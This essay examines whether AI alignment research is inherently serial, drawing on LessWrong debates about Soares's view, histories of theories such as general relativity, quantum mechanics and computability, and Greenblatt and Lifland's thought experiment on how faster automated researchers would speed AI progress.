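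One reader recalled how well groups of brilliant people had done when they worked on a single problem. Another replied that people remember the successes, and gave counterexamples including Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. A LessWrong moderator suggested settling the matter by listing important discoveries and checking whether the distinction between serial and parallel work explained how people had made them.

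### Theory without data

The disagreement about experiments was harder to resolve. In December 2022 a colleague published a summary of Soares's views on AI companies, which repeated the claim that capabilities research helps mostly with parallelizable goals. One reader called this probably their biggest disagreement. Little existing alignment work looked serial to them. They thought much of the conceptual work was confused and would remain so until researchers had real systems that showed traits like planning and strategic awareness. Without such systems, they argued, nobody could tell real progress from a convincing falsehood.

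Another commenter replied that this criticized the work people had done but had little bearing on the work alignment needed. They cited Evan Hubinger's work on inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to give it, as an example of good conceptual research. Such work is hard to divide because a lead researcher's intuitions are hard to share. Small artificial problems could supply some of the missing examples. The first reader then conceded that Hubinger's work had been important, had not needed the data, and was plausibly serial, but still held that most conceptual work suffered from the lack of data.

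A second critic went further and compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which nobody can study separately from how a fusion reactor would work. On this view, a long chain of alignment research that doesn't depend on capabilities is implausible. If some steps toward alignment need results from more capable systems, delaying those systems also delays alignment theory, and not all of the extra years can be used for serial research.

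Soares agreed that more capable systems would teach researchers something about alignment, and that some of the work would have to wait for AGI itself. But people's understanding already lagged far behind the systems they had, so he saw plenty to study. He wanted the theory to be so far along by the time AGI arrived that only a dozen loose ends remained. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023) similarly lists among its "bad arguments" the idea that resources should move away from present safety research because later researchers will know more about how AGI works.

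Soares's answer was reasonable in 2022 if the missing steps concerned systems of that time. It is weaker for questions about long-term planning, which those systems did badly. Developers have since built systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so if the first reader was right, conceptual work should be getting noticeably better.

### Knowing which work is serial

Another objection was that the advice to favour serial work assumes people can recognize it. One commenter said that a lot of research that later proved to be part of the serial bottleneck had looked parallelizable beforehand. When asked why the argument needed perfect foresight, the commenter fell back on a weaker claim, that the worse people are at judging which work is serial, the less priority they should give to work that merely looks serial. This objection weakens the advice about which projects to choose more than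 it weakens the case for delaying AGI, because extra years help with the longest chain whether or not anyone has identified it.

The same commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical science. Engineering is much easier to divide, as wartime technology shows. A defender of Soares replied that he chose such examples because nobody yet knew how to align an AGI even in principle. Once somebody has found a framework, a very large number of engineers can implement and improve it in parallel.

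Both sides could accept this account of engineering, but they disagree about whether alignment has reached that stage. People who think current training methods are roughly the right framework expect the remaining work to be mostly improvements that can be made in parallel. Others think a concept is still missing, because they expect these methods to fail on more capable systems.

### A craft instead of a theory

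One reader found Soares persuasive "provided that success looks only like a comprehensive theory of alignment". The alternative is a craft, a collection of methods that work well enough for AI up to a certain level but have no rigorous theory behind them. If AI improves slowly enough, people could use AI at that level to help develop methods for the next level, and so on. The reader called this alignment escape velocity. The methods would have to stay ahead of the systems at every stage, and the reader expected this to require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people knew how to align.

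The craft also has serial steps, since the methods for one generation of AI must exist before the next generation does. But each step can be short, and nobody has to complete all of them before building anything.

Replying to another critic, the defender of Soares denied that Soares was asking for a perfect theory or a proof of safety. No one can prove by deduction that a particular system is aligned, though some theorems would help people understand the problem. The defender quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he would accept an AGI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out some decisive task, so practical know-how would satisfy them if it worked.

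Soares doubted that it would work, for reasons his colleague summarized. People improve a craft by trial and error, but some errors with AGI would kill everyone, so its makers need to know beforehand which ones to avoid. He also expected a "sharp left turn", a rapid jump in the range of things an AI can do. Methods that had worked on earlier systems might then fail unless somebody understood why they had worked. A commenter dismissed the sharp left turn as a leftover from older predictions of sudden AI progress, and thought that people who reason from first principles without feedback are usually badly wrong. The case for developing a theory through long serial work is much stronger if such a jump is likely. If capabilities grow smoothly, researchers can learn something from each generation of AI about the problems to expect in the next, and they have a fair chance of improving their methods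 in time.

### Proposals for parallelizing theory

*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* (2023), a question posted on LessWrong, assumed Soares's premise and asked for ways around it. It received two answers. Brendan Long suggested treating the researcher like a processor and moving every unnecessary task elsewhere. Other people could mow the lawn and cook, experts could answer questions that would otherwise take the researcher days of reading, and assistants could collect material. Long also recommended putting researchers in touch to discuss ideas. The asker wondered about paying for on-call tutors in higher mathematics and computer science.

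Most of these suggestions help one person get through the same chain of steps sooner. Someone who spends half their working week on errands and searches could double their progress by handing all of that over, which matches Soares's estimate of what support can do. Support can't speed them up much more than that, because they still have to do the thinking themselves and have only so many good hours in a day.

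Nathan Helm-Burger proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and expected perhaps 1 percent to succeed. The questioner correctly objected that this only runs many serial efforts at once. The shortest-path calculation applies to teams as much as to individuals. At a 1 percent success rate, a hundred independent teams have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand are nearly certain of one, but a successful team still needs the full time its path takes.

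He also thought researchers failed to stack because good matches are rare. Based on his time in academia, he estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would share an outlook on a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. He was not surprised that about ten new alignment researchers had produced no match. Ten people form 45 pairs, so by his estimate the chance of at least one good match is between 4 and 20 percent. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, which should include roughly 5 to 25 good matches. If his estimate is roughly right, Soares was judging the field while it was too small for stacking to be likely, and a field ten times the size would contain about a hundred times as many productive partnerships. Finding them would be difficult, because nobody can try out thousands of pairings. Helm-Burger thought good managers were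 undervalued, partly because they keep researchers on a common task.

In the discussion of Soares's 2022 model, another commenter proposed creating smarter researchers and estimated that well-funded projects could produce adults of greatly enhanced intelligence within about 30 years. Such people might need fewer steps to find the theory, but waiting for them would take longer than any one of Soares's 25-year pieces. The commenter offered the idea as another reason to delay AGI.

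Helm-Burger's last suggestion was to train researchers to work closely with the best available AI models and to adapt some models for research. He worried that an AI able to do all the research by itself might already be too dangerous to use, but thought a model could be a valuable tool well before that point.

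## How quickly foundational theories were built in mathematics and physics

Soares's examples of serial work were general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry, each of which he thought required one person to withdraw for years. People who expect a quick theory can point to quantum mechanics or the theory of computation, which small groups worked out in a few years. Five cases are too few for statistics, but they suggest that researchers were often waiting for something other than the next step in a chain of reasoning.

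### Calculus, 1821 to 1872

By the 1680s Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both had a working calculus, but neither could say exactly why it worked. They reasoned with quantities smaller than any positive number but not zero, which the philosopher George Berkeley ridiculed in 1734. Calculus still gave correct answers, and most eighteenth-century mathematicians found other problems more interesting than repairing its foundations.

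Augustin-Louis Cauchy took the first lasting step in 1821, in a textbook for his students in Paris that based calculus on limits. A sequence has the limit L if its terms eventually stay within any chosen distance of L. This definition needs no infinitely small quantities. Bernard Bolzano had published similar ideas in Prague in 1817, but hardly anybody read them.

The next step came out of a mistake in Cauchy's book. He thought he had proved that the sum of infinitely many continuous functions, where it exists, must be continuous too. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel gave an exception, a series of sine waves whose sum jumps at certain points. Joseph Fourier had used series of this kind to study heat. The missing idea was uniform convergence. In ordinary convergence, the number of terms needed to bring the sum within a given margin of error may differ from point to point. Uniform convergence requires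 one number of terms that works at every point, and Cauchy's theorem is true under that condition. Philipp Seidel and George Stokes independently found versions of the idea in about 1847, 21 years after Abel's exception. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who made a case study of this delay, blamed the way mathematicians handled counterexamples. Abel limited himself to a class of series for which the theorem was safe instead of searching the proof for the step that failed.

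The theory of limits also needed a definition of the real numbers. Cauchy assumed that a sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit, but nobody could prove this without such a definition. Richard Dedekind found one in November 1858 while teaching calculus but did not publish it until 1872, the same year Georg Cantor and Eduard Heine published another.

These steps depended on one another, but for 21 of the 51 years mathematicians knew of Abel's exception and had no explanation for it, and for another 14 Dedekind left his definition unpublished. Mathematicians worked on the question only now and then, and little else they wanted to do depended on it. A few dozen of them with a deadline would probably have finished much sooner, so this case is poor evidence that the steps needed half a century of serial work.

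### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Einstein's special relativity of 1905 left out gravity. In 1907 he found a way to include it using the equivalence principle, by which gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) traces his next steps through his research notes. Until 1911 Einstein worked mainly on quantum puzzles and published nothing more about gravity, though he later recalled thinking about it constantly from 1909. Then he realized that astronomers could observe gravity bending light, and he built a theory of unchanging gravitational fields. By August 1912 this work had led him to describe gravity by the metric, a set of functions that fixes distances and times throughout spacetime.

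Einstein now needed equations for the metric and wanted them to be generally covariant, meaning they keep the same form in every coordinate system. He did not know the mathematics for this. Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days and now a mathematics professor at the same institution, searched the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann and several successors had already worked it out, beginning in 1854. Einstein had only lacked someone to direct him to it. He gave Grossmann little credit, writing in a letter of July 1915, quoted in *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012), that Grossmann had guided him through the literature but "contributed nothing of substance to the results". Even if that is true, Grossmann's few weeks of reading may have saved Einstein years.

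Late in 1912 Einstein considered this equation:

R_μν = κ T_μν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it. Together with the conservation of energy, the equation forced the density of ordinary matter to be the same everywhere, so it could not describe even a single star. Einstein found the cure for weak fields by subtracting a term. If he had made the same change in the full equation, he would have had the final theory:

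R_μν − ½ g_μν R = κ T_μν

Einstein did not adopt the corrected equations because they made space slightly curved even around a weak, unchanging source of gravity, and he was sure that space had to be flat there for the theory to agree with Newton's. In fact the equations do give Newton's results, because the curvature has no effect on slowly moving bodies at the accuracy of Newton's theory. Einstein and Grossmann gave up general covariance and published a different theory in 1913.

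Historians disagree about what was missing. *Einstein's 1912-1913 struggles with Gravitation Theory* (2012) excuses him on the ground that nobody yet had the mathematical tools to derive Newton's theory correctly as a special case. Straumann calls it an error of judgement that cost almost three years, and points out that Einstein had warned in an earlier paper that the assumption of flat space might well be wrong. Straumann's account seems more accurate, because Einstein went on to find further justifications for his mistake. He admitted that the lack of covariance was a blemish but then, according to *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, convinced himself that he should have expected it.

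Einstein also had data against the 1913 theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the effect from the 1913 equations and got only 5/12 of the figure the final theory later gave, but Einstein kept the theory. *Einstein and Hilbert* describes him as apparently fed up with the subject by early 1915, when he turned to experiments on magnetism. That autumn he lost confidence in the 1913 equations, went back to his 1912 candidate, and finished the theory in papers dated from 4 to 25 November.

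Einstein spent about four of the eight years mainly on other problems and almost three on the detour, which leaves about a year and a half. That figure underestimates the serial depth, because he was thinking about gravity for some of those four years and the 1913 theory already contained nearly everything else he needed.

The physicist Wolfgang Pauli later said that Einstein had worked out general relativity without simultaneous contributions from others. This is nearly right, but Gunnar Nordström had published rival theories of gravity in 1912 and 1913, and the mathematician David Hilbert took up Einstein's problem in 1915. Hilbert reached closely related equations that November, while he and Einstein were exchanging letters. He needed only months, though he started from years of Einstein's work. If somebody with his training had joined Einstein in 1912, the detour might have been much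 shorter.

### Quantum mechanics, 1925 to 1927

Heisenberg published his first paper on quantum mechanics in 1925, and by 1927 the theory had essentially its modern form. Duncan and Janssen (2020) trace the earlier steps back to 1900 in *Quantization Conditions, 1900–1927*.

| Date | Step | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Max Planck derives the spectrum of heat radiation by counting energy in units of hν, a new constant times the frequency | The measured spectrum and existing statistical physics |
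| 1906 | Einstein shows that the derivation works only if Planck's oscillators can have no energies between these units | Planck's derivation |
| 1913 | Niels Bohr explains the spectrum of hydrogen by allowing electrons only certain orbits | The quantum theory of radiation and British models of the atom |
| 1915–16 | Arnold Sommerfeld and others find a general rule for the allowed orbits | Bohr's atom and Planck's later work |
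| 1924 | Hendrik Kramers finds a formula for how atoms scatter light that refers only to jumps between orbits | Methods for calculating orbits, and Bohr's analogies with classical physics |
| July 1925 | Werner Heisenberg discards the orbits and replaces physical quantities with arrays of numbers for the jumps | Kramers's formula |
| Autumn 1925 | Max Born and Pascual Jordan, and separately Paul Dirac, find the rule that position and momentum obey | Heisenberg's arrays |
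| 1926 | Erwin Schrödinger publishes a wave equation, and he and others connect it with the arrays | Louis de Broglie's idea of matter waves |
| 1926–27 | Jordan and Dirac unify the versions, Heisenberg finds the uncertainty principle and John von Neumann supplies the general mathematics | The earlier versions |

The rule of autumn 1925 is short:

qp − pq = iħ

Here q is position, p is momentum and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For ordinary numbers the left side would be zero. Born saw that Heisenberg's arrays were matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters, and that Heisenberg had rediscovered the usual way of multiplying them. Mathematicians had studied matrices for decades, but physicists had again lacked someone who knew the mathematics. The same had happened in 1916, when the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild noticed that Sommerfeld's rule matched a technique for calculating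 planetary orbits. Duncan and Janssen think that Planck might have made the connection a few months earlier if he had known the technique.

The last stage was quick. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010) gives the dates on which journals received the papers: 29 July 1925 for Heisenberg's, 27 September for Born and Jordan's, and 7 November for Dirac's. A long joint paper by Born, Heisenberg and Jordan, the first authoritative account of the new mechanics, followed on 16 November, 110 days after Heisenberg's.

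Before 1925, physicists were waiting partly for measurements and partly for somebody to give up the mistaken picture of the atom as a small solar system. They could hardly have skipped that picture, because Kramers used classical orbits to derive his formula, and Heisenberg saw that he could do without the orbits only once the formula was finished. *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* shows that the American physicist John Van Vleck had worked along the same lines in 1924. Quantum mechanics is probably the best evidence for serial depth among the five cases, because many able people were working on the problem and still had to go through a mistaken theory to reach the right one. Schrödinger's success weakens this evidence somewhat, because he reached quantum mechanics half a year after Heisenberg without using Kramers's formula. There was therefore more than one chain of steps, though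 both began with the quantum ideas of 1900 to 1913.

### The theory of computation, 1931 to 1936

For more than two thousand years mathematicians used algorithms, step-by-step methods that a person can follow without insight, without having an exact definition of one. They came to need a definition because of a question that Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann made prominent in 1928, which was how to decide whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. Hilbert and Ackermann expected that a method for this existed. Anyone who found one could present it, but proving that there is none requires a definition that covers every possible method.

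Part of the mathematics already existed. Dedekind had written in 1888 about functions that compute each value from earlier values, Thoralf Skolem had shown in 1923 how much arithmetic they cover, and Kurt Gödel had used them in 1931 to prove that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, describes what followed at Princeton, where he was Alonzo Church's student. Church had invented a notation for functions as part of a new system of logic. In early 1932, in a dentist's office, Kleene saw how to express subtraction of one in it, just when Church had nearly convinced himself that this was impossible. Kleene then expressed every computable function the two could think of. By 1934 he and a fellow student, Barkley Rosser, had proved Church's full system of logic inconsistent, but the notation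 remained usable, and Church proposed that it could express everything people can calculate by a fixed method.

Kleene set out to refute this proposal and became a supporter overnight. Gödel found it "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and offered his own definition in 1934, though he wasn't sure that it covered everything either. Church and Kleene proved the two definitions equivalent, and in 1936 Church published a proof that the decision method Hilbert sought cannot exist.

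Alan Turing reached the same conclusion in Cambridge by a shorter route. According to Hoare's *1936* (2004), Turing learned of the problem from a lecture course in 1935, worked on it from that summer until early spring, and had a draft by mid-April 1936. He began with a person calculating on paper and removed everything inessential until he had an imaginary machine. Hoare attributes his success partly to a mind uncluttered by other people's work. Turing didn't need the Princeton results and heard of them only as he was about to send off his paper. Church had published a few months earlier, but Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997).

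Church took about five years and Turing less than one, so the serial depth of the theory after 1931 can't have been more than about a year for somebody who began with the right idea. The theory may not have depended on the work of 1931 either. Emil Post, also at Princeton, had most of the results in 1921. *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens* (De Mol, 2013) describes how Post reduced very general systems of logic to simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols and proved that no method could decide every question about them. He thought that to claim this held for all methods, he first had to analyse every way in which the human mind can set up a finite process. He fell ill at the end of 1921, supported himself by school teaching for most of the next 14 years, and did not publish. There was also very little interest in logic in America at the time. He submitted a full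 account in 1941, and an editor rejected it.

The missing piece was therefore a convincing concept, as believers in serial research would expect. But most of the 15-year delay between Post's results and Turing's paper came from illness, the need to earn a living and the lack of an audience.

### Algebraic geometry, from the late 1950s to 1970

Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about how many solutions such equations have in finite systems of numbers. He suggested that a proof might come from the methods topologists use to count the holes in a shape, but nobody knew how to apply those methods where there is no ordinary notion of distance. Jean-Pierre Serre adapted some of them to algebraic geometry in 1955. Alexander Grothendieck, who began a long correspondence with Serre that year, generalized them in a 1957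 paper. In 1958 he outlined much of the work he would do over the next decade.

Grothendieck's central idea was the scheme, a generalization of the shapes geometers had studied, which let them treat whole numbers and finite number systems with the same geometry. Schemes allowed a new way of counting holes, which Grothendieck developed with Michael Artin and others in a seminar in 1963 and 1964. By the middle of the decade, that work had led to proofs of all but one of Weil's conjectures. Pierre Deligne, Grothendieck's former student, proved the last one in 1973.

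Grothendieck did this work at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES) near Paris. IHES's *Alexander Grothendieck, Permanent Professor from 1958 to 1970* records that he and Jean Dieudonné wrote the first four chapters of the basic treatise, roughly 1,800 pages, between 1960 and 1967. In *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School*, Luc Illusie, Bloch and Drinfeld describe a Tuesday seminar at which Grothendieck gave most of the talks, usually from notes he had prepared. Other people worked out the details and wrote up the results. Illusie knew no algebraic geometry when he came to Grothendieck with a question from another field. Grothendieck told him which objects to consider instead, and although Illusie barely understood the advice, it later proved right.

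Grothendieck spent his most productive years among many colleagues and students, not in withdrawal. Their work fitted together because everybody accepted one person's plan. Soares could not get alignment researchers' work to fit together in this way. The planning itself seems to have been hard to divide among several people. Grothendieck had the outline by 1958, and much of the work of the next 12 years could be done in parallel, although the large theorems were still proved in order. When he left the institute in 1970, the treatise stopped far short of the 13 chapters he had planned.

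The main obstacle was a missing concept, and nobody needed new data or had to wait for opponents to die. Other mathematicians took a while to get used to Grothendieck's abstraction, but they accepted his work quickly and enthusiastically.

### Several discoverers at once

Quantum mechanics had many independent discoveries, which help show how much difference extra people made. Sommerfeld, William Wilson and Jun Ishiwara each found the rule for allowed orbits. Schwarzschild and Paul Epstein explained the effect of electric fields on hydrogen at almost the same time, and Werner Kuhn and Willy Thomas separately found the formula that Heisenberg used in July 1925.

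Losing the first discoverer of a result would have delayed it by roughly the gap between the first discovery and the second. Dirac's paper reached its journal 41 days after Born and Jordan's, so without their work physicists would have had the rule for position and momentum about six weeks later. Adding another theorist of the same quality would probably have saved even less time. Without Church, the negative answer to Hilbert's question would have come a few months later. At such moments a field has as many people as it can use, and the remaining delay comes from steps that must be done in order. This duplication of work is also what the term "parallelization penalty" describes.

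Dirac, and Born and Jordan in Göttingen, had all read Heisenberg's paper. Their agreement therefore suggests that further progress had depended on Heisenberg's step, and that several people could take the next one once he had taken his. It does not show that others were already close to the idea in 1921.

An additional researcher may matter a great deal when nobody else is close to the same result. Einstein had no rival who could have corrected his mistake in 1913, and Post had nobody to finish his work. The leading alignment researchers Soares describes, each with their own approach, are in a position more like Einstein's or Post's than Dirac's. This evidence suggests that extra researchers could save years in alignment if they can find such mistakes or complete such work.

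### Testing Planck's remark

Soares quoted Planck's remark that a new truth wins only when its opponents die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". Among the founders of quantum mechanics and computability, Heisenberg, Dirac and Turing were 23 when they wrote their decisive papers and Jordan was 22, but Born was 42 and Schrödinger 38. The older physicists in Copenhagen and Göttingen helped the younger ones instead of resisting them. Planck himself was slow to accept that an oscillator's energy comes only in fixed amounts. He did so in 1908 and partly took it back in 1911, but Einstein and Bohr went ahead without him. Einstein gave up his own mistaken theory after less than three years, and Gödel changed his mind when he saw a better argument.

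Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the remark statistically for the academic life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From 12,935 elite scientists, they selected the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They identified the subfields around each scientist's recent papers with an algorithm that compares the words and keywords of articles. They then compared how publication changed after the death in two groups: 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite scientist and 31,142 similar ones whose elite scientist was still alive.

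The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. The number by everybody else rose by 8.6 percent, and after five years this rise had offset the fall. The rise among non-collaborators was greatest, at about 38 percent, for papers that ended up in the top 1 percent for citations, and there was no rise for those in the bottom quarter. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and tended not to build on the dead scientist's work.

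The stars probably had not deliberately blocked anyone, since only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In line with this, entry by outsiders rose by about 13 percent after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only about 4 percent after the death of a less cited one, a rise that could be due to chance.

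These results partly support Planck's remark, since eminent people can keep new ideas out of a field, but the results do not support a wait of one generation per idea. The newcomers were often experienced scientists, who could have come earlier if they had felt welcome. Their papers also took the subfields in new directions without overturning existing work, whereas Planck and Soares had in mind the replacement of basic concepts. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier studies of such revolutions, which found little evidence that established scientists accept them more slowly than novices do. The economists also warn against applying their numbers to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, and agent foundations is more like pure mathematics than biomedicine. For alignment, the study supports inviting outsiders in more than it supports expecting three generations of delay.

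### Unfinished theories and the choice of a start date

All five theories succeeded, which is why people remember them. Einstein spent most of his last 30 years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one, so his attempt is left out of lists of theories that took a long time. Omitting such efforts makes theories look quicker to build than they are. Suppose work on five hypothetical theories starts at the same time and takes 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. After 30 years, three are finished, and they took about 12 years on average, but the average for all five is 31. Including efforts that never succeeded would widen the gap.

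Another problem is that nobody can say exactly when a theory began, so each of the five seems to have been built quickly or slowly depending on the starting date chosen.

| Theory | A late start | An early start |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous calculus | 51 years, from Cauchy's textbook | 188 years, from Leibniz's first paper in 1684 |
| General relativity | 3 years, from Einstein's return to Zürich in 1912 | 61 years, from Riemann's geometry in 1854 |
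| Quantum mechanics | 2 years, from Heisenberg's paper | 27 years, from Planck's in 1900 |
| Theory of computation | Under a year, for Turing's own work | 48 years, from Dedekind's in 1888 |
| Grothendieck's geometry | 12 years, from his outline of 1958 | 21 years, from Weil's conjectures |

How long the theories of computation and general relativity took to build depends far more on the chosen start date than on which of the two is being measured. A writer could accurately cite the left-hand figures to argue that theories come quickly, or the right-hand figures to argue that they come slowly.

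The serial depth of each theory lies somewhere between the two columns. The late starts leave out steps that the final burst of work required, and the early starts include long stretches when nobody was working toward the later theory. Riemann, for example, was not trying to explain gravity, and the decades between his lecture and Einstein's notebook were not spent on that problem. For quantum mechanics, the serial depth is probably closer to the figure from the early start, because physicists worked on the quantum almost continuously from about 1906. For computation, it is closer to the figure from the late start.

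### A field without an agreed problem

The count is less arbitrary if it starts when people could first have recognized an answer. By August 1912 Einstein had a list of requirements for his theory. It had to agree with Newton's for weak gravity and slow motion, conserve energy and momentum, include the equivalence principle and treat all coordinate systems alike. Meeting these requirements took three years. Answering Hilbert's question of 1928 took eight years, and proving Weil's conjectures took 24. Quantum mechanics had no single question of this kind, but any theory had to match a growing stock of measurements.

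Agent foundations has no agreed list of requirements, and its researchers disagree with their critics about whether present AI systems supply useful measurements. The five cases are therefore weak evidence of how long its theory will take. The quick progress in them mostly came after somebody had stated the problem well, and the time before that varied too much to support a forecast. The cases are consistent with a theory of alignment being completed in a few years or in many decades.

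Computation is the most encouraging precedent. Mathematicians were using the idea of a mechanical method before anyone could define it. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is in a similar position, because it needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently, and nobody has defined that precisely. Turing defined a mechanical method in months. But he had Hilbert's question to work on, and could tell that his definition was good enough when it settled the question.

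That history is also somewhat reassuring about researchers who each follow their own approach. Church, Gödel, Turing and Post started from four different ideas, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. In a subject without experiments, such agreement is one of the few signs that people have found a real concept. If several independent accounts of agency proved equivalent, the years of work on separate programmes would not have been wasted. But agreement alone did not satisfy Gödel, who wanted a definition that visibly matched what people mean by calculation.

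A badly stated problem can also take up more time than a hard one. Einstein's requirements were sound, but he misinterpreted two of them, and those mistakes account for most of his three years. In 1920 Post began looking for a single method that would decide every question in mathematics. After about nine months he came to doubt that one existed, because he could not predict the behaviour of some very simple systems of rules. More colleagues might have led him to that doubt sooner, but only if some of them had been willing to question the goal.

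## Whether fast automated researchers supply serial time

Einstein, Church and Grothendieck thought at human speed, but an automated researcher might think many times faster. A theory that would take humans decades of serial thought could then take months. The time saved depends on how much of the work is thinking and on whether anyone can check the results.

### Three imaginary companies

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the value of extra speed, with help from Eli Lifland, a forecaster. Their *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three companies that are trying to improve AI. All three have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) running for a year, but they differ in their staff and in how long the staff have to use it.

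| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its 200,000 AI copies match the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. AutomatedCorp has the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp, but to researchers working at that speed, the chips would seem to run 50 times more slowly.

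The thought experiment includes SlowCorp because people find it easier to imagine. Its 800 ordinary researchers have a week, which is barely enough time to run one round of experiments and think about the results. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its own year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, because it again multiplies working time by 50 and adds more and better staff. If the first step makes progress at least ten times faster, the second should too, and his best guess for the second is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than today's companies, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the level humans happen to have reached.

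Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible explanations. Extra staff help less in a large organisation than in a small one, and Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making the second increase in staff ten times as large as the first. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each roughly triples effective labour. People also lose time when they start a job or switch between jobs, so a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year. A company may also depend mainly on its few best researchers, and SlowCorp loses these people while AutomatedCorp only gets more of them.

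A more general objection is that research needs both labour and computing power, as wheat needs both water and land. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow far less, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly improve the harvest. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, since the computing power it uses grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and companies have never been able to buy faster employees at any price. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only mediocre researchers. They could doubt that human researchers would add much, worrying that the returns had already run out. Humans need specific evidence to assume that they are better placed than these aliens.

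Readers objected to the SlowCorp side of the comparison. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and one commenter pointed out that nobody would know what to do with them, because developers have built their methods around a very different ratio. If researchers' time had always been that scarce, developers would have automated far more routine work, and SlowCorp would do better. Some of its slowness therefore comes from unsuitable methods, and AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding benefit from its extra speed. Another commenter preferred a SlowCorp whose staff come in for one four-hour session a year over 50 years, while 200,000 chips run continuously. The staff would do about the same amount of thinking as before but could wait for long experiments, and the commenter expected them to achieve much more. Both objections suggest that the original SlowCorp exaggerates the harm of having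 little time to think, which lowers the estimate for AutomatedCorp but does not make it small.

### Speed against headcount

A third commenter worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt answered with the harshest parallelization penalty he had heard of, an exponent of 0.4. At that value, 50 times as many researchers count as only about 5 times the labour, but AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times faster, and the penalty does not apply to speed. With n times as many researchers, each s times as fast:

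effective labour = s × n^λ

The advantage of speed is easiest to see when the total amount of thinking stays the same, so each row below describes 250 times as much thinking as before.

| Researchers | Speed of each | Effective labour at λ = 0.4 | Effective labour at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 times as many | Human | 9 times | 63 times |
| 5 times as many | 50 times human | 95 times | 167 times |
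| No more than before | 250 times human | 250 times | 250 times |

Fast copies may cost more to run, because hardware is usually more efficient when it runs many slow copies together. They would still be better value at the harsher exponent. If each step of fast thinking cost five times as much, a company could not afford to add workers, but speed alone would give it 50 times the labour, compared with 9 times from the larger workforce.

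Even these figures overstate the benefit of adding people when a theory depends on a long chain of steps, because extra people don't shorten the chain. Trammell's proposed ceiling on parallel work would widen the difference further.

AutomatedCorp has 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff, or about 160 times the labour if λ is 0.3. Yet Greenblatt expects only 20 times the progress, presumably because computing power for experiments stays fixed. If Altair is right that agent foundations seldom needs experiments, faster thinking could help that field more than it helps the development of more capable AI. The economic growth that worried Yudkowsky in 2013 would have had the opposite effect, because he expected it to bring mainly more researchers and computers.

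### Soares's 25 years, compressed

At 50 times human speed, each of the 25-year pieces in Soares's 2022 model would take six months. But if a tenth of the work must still run at human speed, that part takes 2.5 years and the rest takes 0.45 years, for a total of almost three years.

| Share of the work at human speed | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 50 times faster | Other work instantaneous |
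|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 6 months | No time |
| 1 percent | 2.7 years | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10 percent | 4.8 years | 2.95 years | 2.5 years |
| 25 percent | 8.1 years | 6.6 years | 6.3 years |

With a slow share of a tenth, researchers who thought infinitely fast would finish only five months sooner than researchers who thought at 50 times human speed. If Soares's four pieces form a single chain of 100 years, researchers at 50 times human speed would need almost 12 years to complete it with the same slow share.

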